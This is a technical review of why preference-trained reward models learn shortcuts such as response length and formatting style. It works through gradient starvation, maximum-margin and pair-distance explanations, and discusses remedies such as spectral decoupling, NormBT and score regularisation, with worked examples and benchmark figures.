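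The second test used the celebrity photographs of CelebA, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, and a network with ordinary training classified 40.35% of that group correctly. Spectral decoupling raised this to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. A method that used information about gender reached 87.78% on the same group. For this test, Pezeshki and colleagues modified the spectral decoupling penalty to pull the outputs towards a separate target for each hair colour, and they tuned its four settings to get the best result for the group with the lowest accuracy. Dark hair was far more common than blond, so some of the gain may come from rebalancing the two classes.

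### When length and quality always agree

Preference data allow a simpler calculation. Suppose the score is $w_\ell$ times a response's length plus $w_q$ times its quality, and every chosen response is 4 units longer and 1 unit better than the rejected one. The margin on every pair is

$$m = 4w_\ell + w_q.$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $4\eta(1-\sigma(m))$ to $w_\ell$ and $\eta(1-\sigma(m))$ to $w_q$. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay in a 4:1 ratio throughout training. The margin is then $m = 17w_q$, so when it reaches 3, the quality weight is 3/17, or about 0.18, compared with 3 if quality were the only feature.

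Part of that gap arises because a model trained on quality alone takes about 17 times as long to reach the same margin. If the model with both features trains for that long, its quality weight still rises only to 0.35, because its residuals are tiny for most of the run and provide little training signal. The low quality weight causes errors when length and quality conflict. At a margin of 3, the model assigns a 93% probability that a response 4 units longer and 1 unit worse is the better one.

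Weight decay makes the weights settle at finite values. With a decay coefficient of 0.27 per pair, the quality weight settles at 1.0 when quality is the only feature and at 0.18 when length is also present.

The formal definition does not strictly apply to this example, because all the pairs have the same feature differences. The decomposition therefore yields a single direction, four parts length to one part quality, and there is no second feature to starve. Singular directions are mixtures that depend on the data, and they need not match properties a person would recognize, such as length or quality. Anyone testing the definition on a reward model would first have to show that the directions correspond to such properties.

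For the same reason, spectral decoupling would not help here. It would stop the margin from growing, but its gradient also points along the 4:1 direction, so it would leave the ratio unchanged. A penalty on outputs can help the model learn a neglected feature only if some pairs distinguish that feature from the shortcut.

The optimiser matters too. An idealised version of Adam, which moves every weight by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient, would keep $w_\ell$ and $w_q$ equal. Both would be 0.6 at a margin of 3, and quality would have more than three times the weight that gradient descent gives it. (In a real network the two properties are spread across many parameters, so this advantage may be smaller.)

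### When the labels are noisy

Real preference data are much noisier. Suppose instead that length agrees with the label in 60% of pairs and quality in 75%, independently given the label. Length differences still have size 4 and quality differences size 1. A feature's contribution here means the amount it adds to the margin when it agrees with the label, which is $4w_\ell$ for length and $w_q$ for quality.

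At the start, all residuals are 0.5. The length weight grows at a rate of 0.5 × 4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, so length's contribution grows at 1.6. Quality's contribution grows at 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25. Length's contribution therefore grows more than six times as fast as quality's, even though length is the poorer cue.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar condition for very wide image classifiers. A shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of examples leads early in training when its strength times $(2p-1)$ exceeds the strength of the core feature. A shortcut that agrees with the label only half the time therefore cannot lead, however strong it is. *ENCORE* (2025), which builds safety rewards from weighted rules, shows that a purely random rule gains little weight because the updates to its weight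 cancel on average.

At the optimum, each contribution equals the log-odds of the feature's accuracy, which is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ for length and $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ for quality. Quality overtakes length because the data are noisy, so fitting length leaves most of the training signal in place. Once length's contribution reaches 0.41, the residual is 0.4 on pairs where the longer response won and 0.6 on pairs where the shorter one did. The average is 0.48, barely below the initial 0.5, so the push on quality falls only from 0.25 to 0.24.

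More generally, if a shortcut is right with probability $p$ and its margin matches its accuracy, a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of the initial training signal remains for an independent feature. Researchers have measured accuracies of 56 to 63% for length in preference data, which would leave between 93% and 99% of the signal. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time would leave 19%. Severe starvation therefore requires a shortcut that predicts nearly all the preferences, and length is far less accurate than that. Even if several shortcuts together reached 75% accuracy with equal confidence on every pair, three quarters of the signal would remain.

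Quality is still slow to learn in this example. If we measure training time as the learning rate times the number of steps, length reaches about 90% of its final contribution at 0.6, and quality does so at nearly 12. This is mainly because the differences in quality are small, since removing length from the data would shorten quality's time by less than 5%. The table gives the two contributions at several stopping points, and at the optimum under two penalties.

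| Training | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 0.6 units | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Stopped after 2 units | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Run to the optimum | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Run to the optimum, weight decay of 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Run to the optimum, spectral decoupling of 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Weight decay hurts quality more because it penalises weights. To make the same contribution as length, quality needs a weight four times as large, so it incurs sixteen times the penalty. Spectral decoupling penalises the margin, so both contributions shrink and quality stays about three times as large.

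In the early-stopped model, quality contributes too little to the reward, while length contributes no more than the labels justify. If longer responses also tended to be better, training would at first attribute some of quality's effect to length, and a model stopped early would overrate length as well.

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, observed similar differences in speed in a language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies a logistic loss to preferences without training a separate reward model, to teach Llama-2-7B to agree or disagree with statements about personality and beliefs. The loss fell faster for topics whose two kinds of statement were further apart in the model's last hidden state, even when they trained on two topics at once. But each statement belonged to only one topic, so one topic's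 feature was not fitting the examples that would have trained another's.

### Does starvation last in reward models?

In the noisy example, starvation is temporary unless training stops early, weight decay is strong or the model memorises its data. Developers commonly apply weight decay through AdamW, which shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000002. Even with a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps at that rate would shrink a weight by about 0.02%, which is much too little to preserve a shortcut.

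Early stopping is a more serious possibility, because reward models usually train for only one epoch, or pass through the data. *Nemotron-Cascade*, for example, reports better results from one epoch than from longer schedules.

One epoch may be long enough. It may include thousands of steps, but converting them into the example's units requires knowing how large length and quality are in the model's hidden states. Worse results in a second epoch don't prove that the model had finished learning about quality, because a second pass can teach it more about quality while also letting it memorise individual pairs, and the memorisation can hide the improvement. Training on new pairs instead avoids this problem. If early stopping matters, adding more pairs should reduce the excess reliance on length. The WorldPM results suggest that it does, but simplicity bias also predicts this.

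Memorisation could make starvation permanent because it makes noisy data separable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. If the model can score each response separately, the loss on that single comparison keeps falling as the margin between the two scores grows without limit. The label has a 27% chance of being wrong, in which case the model learns with unlimited confidence that the worse response is better. Most pairs in a preference dataset are also compared only once.

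Suppose a reward model has learned to prefer longer responses and then memorises the 40% of pairs where length misleads. All the residuals approach zero, including those that would have kept training the model to recognise quality. Something similar apparently happened to the image classifiers of Shah and colleagues, which memorised the exceptions to a 95% reliable feature and never learned a feature that had no exceptions.

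In a single epoch, however, memorisation can hardly weaken the training signal for quality, because training computes each pair's residual before the model has learned from that pair. The exception is a dataset in which the same response appears in several pairs, such as the Community dataset, where each turn of a conversation has four candidate responses and supplies about three pairs.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on 25 random subsets each of PRISM and Community, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and absent for the other five. They measured how much the models memorised a pair by how much more probability the 20 gave to its correct label than the other five did. The models did best on their training pairs when people had strongly preferred one response, but a strong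 preference made little difference when the pair was new. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorise easy pairs, when ideally they would generalise to those and memorise only the difficult ones.

That pattern does not quite match the route to permanent starvation, in which a model memorises exceptions to a shortcut. For PRISM it may also have a simpler cause, since the training objective used the strength of each preference. The evidence on model identity is a closer match. PRISM includes responses from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to prefer the style of some of them. When a usually preferred model had lost a comparison, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on new ones. They had memorised cases that went against their preference, as permanent starvation would require. The study did not measure whether this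 memorisation reduced what they learned about quality.

Starvation may be more likely for other shortcuts than for length. In safety training, for example, the correct response to a harmful request is often a standard refusal, which a model may recognise from a few words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that when reasoning models are trained on safety, learning such cues quickly removes most of the loss, whereas varied reasoning tasks keep producing errors that force the model to learn more. The paper calls its analysis heuristic and does not study reward models, but the same argument applies to any part of a preference dataset where one cue predicts nearly all the labels. A reward model could get plenty of signal about quality overall and still learn little about why a particular request is harmful.

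### The missing experiment

Spectral decoupling would be easy to try on a reward model. Comparisons determine only differences in score, so the natural penalty is on the squared margin:

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2, \qquad m = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

Apparently nobody has published such a test, or tested the formal definition of starvation on a reward model built from a language model.

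Several methods use similar losses for other reasons. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports trying a loss based on squared error around a target margin, which resembles the modified penalty for CelebA. It was one of several losses meant to improve overall performance by widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term that restrains the margin as the predicted preference approaches certainty, to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

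A useful experiment would compare the penalty's effect after one epoch and after several. In one epoch on noisy pairs, length should starve other features only slightly, so the penalty should do little to raise reliance on quality relative to length. After several epochs, memorisation should have shrunk the residuals, so a penalty that kept them from vanishing should make more difference. The test would need to use pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better and check whether the penalty makes the model rank more of them correctly. Lower scores for long responses would not be enough evidence, since the penalty shrinks every margin.

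## The maximum-margin account: a shortcut can win even when training runs to the end

Unlike gradient starvation, which concerns the training signal, the maximum-margin account concerns the solution that training approaches. Even with unlimited training time, a model trained with the logistic loss can rely on a shortcut and memorise the exceptions, because this may take smaller weights than relying on the feature that determines the label. Like the lasting form of starvation, this account requires separable data.

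### Why training favours small weights

On separable data, many different settings of a linear model classify every example correctly. Doubling the weights of any of them doubles every margin and lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights, and training makes them grow without limit. Only their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent it converges to the direction of

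$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_k(w) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } k,$$

where $m_k(w)$ is the margin on example $k$. These are the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The same direction gives the widest possible smallest margin for weights of a fixed size, hence the name.

This happens because the residual is close to $e^{-m}$ at large margins, so an example with a margin of 20 has about 1/22,000 as much influence on the weights as one with a margin of 10. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins still have much influence, and the weights grow in whatever direction raises those margins. The initial weights and the learning rate don't affect the final direction, as long as the learning rate is small enough.

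Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the gap between the current direction and the final one usually shrinks only as $1/\log t$, so it only halves between a thousand steps and a million. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger weights made the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes.

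None of this favours shortcuts by itself. Suppose that quality always agrees with the label and differs by 1 within each pair, while length differs by 4 and agrees with the label in 90% of pairs. The margin is $w_q + 4w_\ell$ when length agrees and $w_q - 4w_\ell$ when it does not. The smallest weights that make both margins at least 1 are $w_q = 1$ and $w_\ell = 0$, so a model that trained for long enough would stop using length. It would keep relying on length only if it had some other way to fit the pairs where length disagrees with the label.

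### Memorising the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model that other way. Each of their examples has a label $y = \pm 1$ and an input

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta).$$

The first coordinate is $Bz$, where $B = 10$ and the shortcut $z = \pm 1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time. The second coordinate, the core feature, is the label itself, so a model that puts all its weight there is always right. The remaining coordinates, $\delta$, are random noise.

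The experiment trained a model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but even after 50,000 epochs it got fewer than 40% of the test examples right. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. Its loss on the training examples where the shortcut was wrong approached zero, so it had fitted them through their noise. A network with 200 hidden units was also still below 50% accuracy on the same test after 40,000 epochs.

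Comparing squared norms (the sums of the squared weights) shows why this could be the solution with the smallest weights. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, which gives a squared norm of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives a margin of 1 on the examples where it is right and adds 0.01 to the squared norm. On the exceptions, the shortcut contributes −1, so the noise has to add 2 to bring the margin to 1.

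The model can add that amount by storing the noise of each exception in its weights. With $d$ noise coordinates, an exception's noise vector has a squared length of about $d$. Adding $2/d$ times this vector, with the sign of the label, raises that example's margin by 2 and costs $4/d$ in squared norm. Other examples have unrelated noise, so their margins change by much smaller random amounts. For $k$ exceptions, the total cost is roughly

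$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With 100 noise coordinates per exception, this comes to 0.05, a twentieth of the value for the core feature alone. A model that relies mostly on the core feature can also lower its value by using noise, but a bound in Puli and colleagues' proof puts the lowest value for such a model at about 0.07. Their Theorem 1 shows more generally that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data and both the number of noise coordinates and the scale of the shortcut are large enough.

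The theorem does not cover the paper's own experiment. The proof requires more than 80 noise coordinates per exception, and its loose constants raise that to millions, whereas the experiment had about three. With three, the formula gives about 1.35 for the shortcut solution, more than for the core feature. The formula also ignores overlaps between the noise vectors, which increase that figure far more when there are so few coordinates. The maximum-margin solution for that dataset should therefore rely mainly on the core feature. If so, the model failed because it was still far from the limit after 50,000 epochs, and the experiment is better evidence of how slowly a model stops relying on a shortcut than of which solution training eventually reaches.

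Even so, the theorem adds to the two earlier accounts. Both features are linear, so the version of simplicity bias based on counting linear pieces can't explain a preference for either. The factor $B$ is what Hermann and colleagues call amplification, and here it can determine even the solution training would reach given unlimited time, provided the model has enough capacity to memorise.

### Equal margins as a remedy

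Maximum-margin training puts a lower limit on every margin but no upper limit, so the margins can be very unequal. A shortcut raises them on most examples and lowers them on the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that, in their linear set-up with more examples than coordinates, a model with exactly the same positive margin on every training example must use the core feature alone. If it gave the shortcut any weight, the noise coordinates would have to cancel the resulting difference in margins on every example, and there are too few of them to do that.

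They therefore proposed losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. One follows the ordinary logistic loss up to the threshold and its mirror image beyond it. Another is spectral decoupling, which they justify by its effect on margins rather than by gradient starvation. On the artificial data, these losses raised test accuracy to 100% or close to it, in some cases within 5,000 epochs.

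They also tested four such losses on three standard datasets. The background is a shortcut for the type of bird in Waterbirds, gender is a shortcut for hair colour in CelebA, and mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for whether an online comment is toxic in CivilComments. The table shows accuracy on the group where each method did worst, with ranges covering the four losses. "With group labels" means that Puli and colleagues used information about the shortcut to choose training settings and decide when to stop training.

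| Dataset | Ordinary loss, with group labels | Margin control, with group labels | Ordinary loss, without | Margin control, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The gains are consistent, although each figure averages only two runs. But the gains do not show that the ordinary models failed by approaching a maximum-margin solution. Training used Adam and stopped early, and the best ordinary model for CelebA came from epoch 13. Changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted that model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, which would have the same effect as their losses. The results would also fit gradient starvation, since a loss that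 stops margins from growing also stops residuals from vanishing.

### Shortcuts that survive margin control

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that maximum margin cannot be the whole explanation, because shortcuts can persist when training holds margins down. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters. The large clusters contain examples that fit the shortcut, and the small ones contain exceptions. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the best linear model under squared loss gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

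$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance within cluster $i$ along each coordinate.

For example, suppose each of two classes has one cluster with 45% of the data and one with 5%, and every cluster centre is 1 unit from the origin. If the variance is 1, the weight is 0.45/1.45 = 0.31 for a large cluster and 0.05/1.05 = 0.05 for a small one. The model then correctly classifies about 76% of the examples in the large clusters but only 54% of those in the small ones. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and the model classifies almost all the examples correctly.

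The difference arises because any weight also passes the random variation within the clusters through to the output, which increases the squared error on all the data, while the weight's benefit is limited to its own cluster. When the variation is large, a direction that helps 5% of the examples therefore gets only a small weight. These weights are optimal for unlimited data, so more training would not change them. The formula thus describes neither a delay in learning, as in gradient starvation, nor a tendency towards wide margins.

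Lim and colleagues connect this to margin control by considering a very strong spectral decoupling penalty. This penalty shrinks all the outputs towards zero, so every residual approaches 0.5. All the examples then influence the weights equally. The ratios between the weights approach those under squared loss, so any shortcut that squared loss favours remains.

The apparent conflict with Puli and colleagues' result about equal margins comes from different assumptions about the data. In Puli and colleagues' data, one coordinate equals the label exactly. Squared loss can reach zero using that coordinate alone, so a strong penalty would also lead the model to the core feature when there are more examples than coordinates. Lim and colleagues' clusters vary in every direction, so every feature is noisy. As the variance shrinks, their model's weights become nearly equal too. Margin control should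 thus work well when a model can detect the core feature precisely, and less well when that detection is noisy.

Experiments by Lim and colleagues give some support to the argument. When trained on digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, a small network reached about 92% accuracy on balanced test data with logistic loss, squared loss or spectral decoupling, compared with over 98% for ordinary digits. The evidence from Waterbirds and CelebA is much weaker. On Waterbirds, the networks' predictions matched a "shortcut label" 83% of the time and the true label 82% of the time. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. Lim and colleagues also based the shortcut labels on the networks' own test predictions, so a close match is unsurprising.

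They also trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs where the animal's colour was a shortcut. A network that started from random weights relied on colour, but one pretrained on a collection that included cats and dogs relied more on the animal itself. This result is more relevant to reward models, which also start from pretrained networks.

### Could reward models reach the limit?

Preference labels are too noisy for any general rule to fit them all, so the data become separable only if the model can memorise individual pairs. A final linear layer with 4,096 inputs can typically fit arbitrary labels on up to about twice that many pairs, or roughly 8,000, and many preference datasets are much larger. But training also adjusts the layers below it, which have far more capacity to memorise.

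Verhoeven and colleagues found signs that reward models memorise their data in this way when they see it repeatedly. The training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, and this pattern continued in longer runs. The researchers took this to mean that the models had memorised all the pairs. The PRISM pairs that the models got right in training but wrong when held out tended to have very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. On unseen pairs, the models fell back on favouring longer and more complex responses.

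Puli and colleagues' model divided its data in the same way, using the shortcut for most examples and memorising the exceptions. However, any model that learns a rough rule and then memorises the exceptions would show this pattern, whether or not it was approaching a maximum-margin solution. Verhoeven and colleagues measured these patterns after three epochs, when the models were less accurate on held-out pairs than they had been after one. Accuracy fell from 72% to 69% on Community and from 65% to 63% on PRISM. Longer training did not reduce accuracy in this way in Soudry and colleagues' image experiment.

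Developers have reasons to stop training well before this point. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, says that reward model performance collapsed during a second epoch on the same data. The developers therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on about 350,000 better ones in a second stage. After a few thousand steps, a model would still be far from a limit that it approaches at a rate of $1/\log t$.

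The same developers also used soft labels, which assign a probability to each preference instead of treating it as certain. The target was 0.999 for their most trusted pairs, so the loss is lowest at a margin of 6.9, and 0.5 for ties, so the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. With such targets, the loss is lowest at finite margins even if the model can fit every pair, so the weights no longer grow without limit. Giving every pair the same soft label would be a form of margin control, because the loss would be lowest when all the margins were equal.

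The choice of optimiser also complicates this account. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam did not converge to the usual maximum-margin solution even after 2 million epochs. According to *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025), Adam tends towards the widest margin for a given size of the largest single weight, not for a given sum of squares. Spreading memorised exceptions over many small weights would then barely change the largest weight, so this bias could favour shortcuts even more. However, Puli and colleagues cite work that found Adam's bias to be similar to that of gradient descent. Reward models are also far from linear. *Position* (2026) notes that the maximum-margin result extends to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant, but language models do not generally meet this condition exactly.

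The maximum-margin account is thus unlikely to explain length bias in a reward model that sees a large, noisy dataset once. It is more plausible when a model trains for many epochs on a small dataset with clean, hard labels, such as pairs of mathematical answers checked by a program. If most of the correct answers were also longer, the account predicts that the model could rank every training pair correctly and still prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones in new pairs. More epochs would not fix this, but equal soft labels should help if the model can detect correctness cleanly. *Position* proposes a sign for complex networks that researchers could use to check whether the model was approaching a maximum-margin solution. After training error reaches zero, the margins should keep growing relative to the size of the weights.

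## The pair-distance account: comparisons between very different responses get the largest updates

Gradient starvation and the maximum-margin account both depend on the residual, which shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly. The size of an update also depends on the distance between the two responses' final hidden states. If length differences increase that distance, pairs of very unequal length could influence a reward model more than pairs that differ by one decisive mistake.

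### The second factor in the gradient

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the usual description of the Bradley–Terry gradient as "implicit hard-example mining", because the residual gives the most weight to pairs the model has not yet learned. Xie and colleagues showed that this description is incomplete. The gradient for the final layer's weights $w$ also contains the difference between the two hidden states, so its size is exactly

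$$\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert = (1-\sigma(m))\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert,$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the chosen and the rejected response.

Suppose the model misranks two pairs by the same amount, with a margin of −1, which gives a residual of 0.73. If the hidden states are 10 units apart in the first pair and 1 unit apart in the second, the gradients have sizes 7.3 and 0.73. The model would have to rank the distant pair correctly by a margin of about 2.5 before that pair's gradient fell to 0.73, the size of the gradient for the close pair while it is still misranked.

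The difference in how much the margins change is even larger. A gradient step moves $w$ along $h_c-h_r$, which raises the pair's own margin in proportion to the residual times the squared distance. One step therefore raises the distant pair's margin 100 times as much as the close pair's.

For the rest of the network, with parameters $\phi$, the result is weaker. Let $J_c$ and $J_r$ be the matrices of derivatives of the two hidden states with respect to $\phi$. The gradient is then

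$$\nabla_\phi L = -(1-\sigma(m))\,(J_c-J_r)^\top w.$$

Xie and colleagues assume that the network is smooth, in the sense that $\lVert J_c-J_r\rVert \le K\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$ for some constant $K$. The size of the whole gradient then satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert \le (1-\sigma(m))\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert\,\sqrt{1+K^2\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that distant pairs get large updates throughout the network. The assumption can also fail, because two very different texts could have nearly the same final hidden state and still depend on the parameters in different ways.

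The approximation seems to be good in practice. Xie and colleagues compared the distance between hidden states with the size of the margin's gradient over the whole network. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the two correlated at 0.93. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of reward training and 0.93 after some training.

### Close pairs are often reasoning pairs

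Xie and colleagues then looked at pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models with four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning). They grouped pairs with nearly equal margins so that the residual hardly varied within a group. In each group, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses' hidden states.

Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients on average. In one pair, two programs meant to find the largest prime factor of a number differ only in one variable name, which makes the second program wrong. A typical Safety pair compares a refusal with a harmful answer, so almost all of the text differs.

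These measurements don't show that the weak updates cause mistakes. To test that, Xie and colleagues changed the weights of the pairs during training. Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$v = \frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats $v$ as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower its loss just by pushing hidden states apart to reduce the weight.

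If $\mu$ is 5.5 in the earlier example, the distant pair gets a weight of 0.55 and the close pair a weight of 5.5, so both gradients have size 4.0. A step would still raise the distant pair's margin ten times as much, because the weight cancels only one of the two factors of distance. The running average is needed because distances drift during training. Without it, the Gemma model's average score on RewardBench was 67.78%, compared with 73.57% for the full method and 72.25% for the ordinary loss.

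The table gives accuracy in two categories. Unified-Feedback is a broad collection of comparisons, and Skywork is a curated one. Each model trained on 80,000 pairs.

| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Chat-Hard, ordinary loss | Chat-Hard, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.41% | 80.71% | 40.35% | 39.80% |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.70% | 76.93% | 49.89% | 49.78% |
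| Gemma, Skywork | 77.46% | 80.71% | 73.36% | 73.46% |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.05% | 74.60% | 78.29% | 78.73% |

Reasoning improved in all four settings, while Chat-Hard hardly changed. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds and half the data, Reasoning improved by 5.2 ± 2.1 percentage points. Where the two models disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers came mostly from pairs with small distances, as the account predicts.

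Some of the gain may have a simpler cause. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each combined update without changing the balance between pairs, raised the Gemma model's Reasoning score to 77.96%, about half of NormBT's improvement. That was a single run, so the difference could be chance. A version of NormBT that used the angle between the hidden states instead of the distance scored 75.37%, no better than the ordinary loss. This is better evidence for the account, because the distance appears in the gradient and a method that works by correcting the gradient should need it.

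NormBT could also do harm on noisier data. Two responses may be close because they differ by a subtle mistake, or because they are near-duplicates and the label is arbitrary. NormBT gives extra weight to both kinds of pair. Xie and colleagues excluded pairs with identical ratings, which removed many of the arbitrary labels.

### Earlier evidence from direct preference optimisation

Xie and colleagues trained with SGD, but distant pairs should still dominate the direction of a batch's update under Adam and AdamW, because these optimizers rescale each parameter's step but not each pair's contribution. Im and Li's DPO experiments support this, since their model learned faster on topics whose two kinds of statement were further apart.

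They called the distance between the average hidden states of the two kinds of statement the topic's distinguishability. They proved that, under some conditions on the spread of the data, the change in the output layer after $t$ steps is at most proportional to $t$ times this distance. Like the bound for the whole network, this is only an upper limit, and the weights may change more slowly.

A second result covers training on several topics at once. If $b_i$ is the difference between the two averages for topic $i$, the first update points along the mean of these differences, $\bar b$, and improves topic $i$ in proportion to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. If two topics have differences at right angles, with lengths 10 and 1, the first topic gains 100 times as much as the second, the same ratio as for the two misranked pairs.

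The theory therefore predicts how unevenly a model will learn two topics at once. When Im and Li trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B with AdamW, the gap between the two topics' losses was large for topics with very different predicted learning speeds and small for a pair with closer speeds. Topics trained one at a time followed a similar order in Mistral-7B.

However, distance was more useful in their experiments than it is in reward modelling. The statements were in the prompts, and the model relied on the difference between their hidden states to agree with some and disagree with others. Two responses in a preference pair may be far apart for reasons unrelated to which is better. If those differences are also unrelated to the labels, the updates they cause will mostly cancel over many pairs, adding noise but no consistent bias. Length differences do not cancel completely, because the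 longer response wins somewhat more often than it loses.

### A preference for style survives the remedy

If pair distance were the main cause of length bias, NormBT should make reward models much better at preferring a short correct answer to a long wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this preference. For each prompt, it contains a good response and a worse one, usually with a factual or logical error, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It compares every version of the good response with every version of the worse one.

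In the Easy comparisons, the good response has the more elaborate style. In the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the bad response is more elaborate. In the chat category, concise good responses average 40 tokens, while bad responses with Markdown average 489.

One of their examples shows how little a decisive error can affect a score. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding another clause to the wrong sentence raised the score to 4.66.

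Xie and colleagues tested one pair of their models on RM-Bench. NormBT raised Hard accuracy only from 29.49% to 32.46%. Normal accuracy rose from 59.53% to 60.66%, and Easy accuracy fell from 84.59% to 83.81%. Random guessing would score 50% on every split, so a failure to notice errors does not fully explain the Hard score. A model that ignored style would score about as well on Hard as on Normal. The NormBT model still preferred the more elaborate response in about two thirds of the Hard comparisons, even though it chose the better response more often than not when the styles matched.

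A rough calculation puts the two influences on the same scale. Suppose the margins in each split follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that a more elaborate style adds a fixed amount to a response's score. The ordinary model's accuracies then imply that style was worth about 0.78 standard deviations and being the better response about 0.24. With NormBT, the figures are 0.72 and 0.27. Style still counted for more than two and a half times as much as quality. (The Hard split combines length with formatting, so it cannot separate their effects.)

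### Restraining the scores instead of reweighting the pairs

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, had already derived the same expression for the final layer's gradient but drew a different conclusion. They found that the overall size of that layer's weights stays almost the same during reward training. Training must therefore widen the margins by pushing the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses further apart or by aligning their difference better with $w$. In the models they measured, the average distance grew over the epoch and varied more across pairs, so the distance is partly a product of training.

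Hong and colleagues blamed this growth for reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar responses. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared average of all the scores in a batch:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i})+r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $n$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They intend the penalty to restrain extreme scores, but it is not obvious why it would, since large positive and negative scores can cancel in the average. The gradient they give for the penalty, however, shrinks every score separately.

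Whatever the mechanism, the penalty had a considerable effect on RM-Bench accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Skywork pairs, the strongest penalty raised Hard accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 81.9% and Normal accuracy from 74.0% to 72.5%. By the same rough calculation, the value of style fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.38, while the value of quality fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. Other developers trained the baseline model, so different training settings could explain some of the change. But the shift grew steadily with the strength of the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused most of it.

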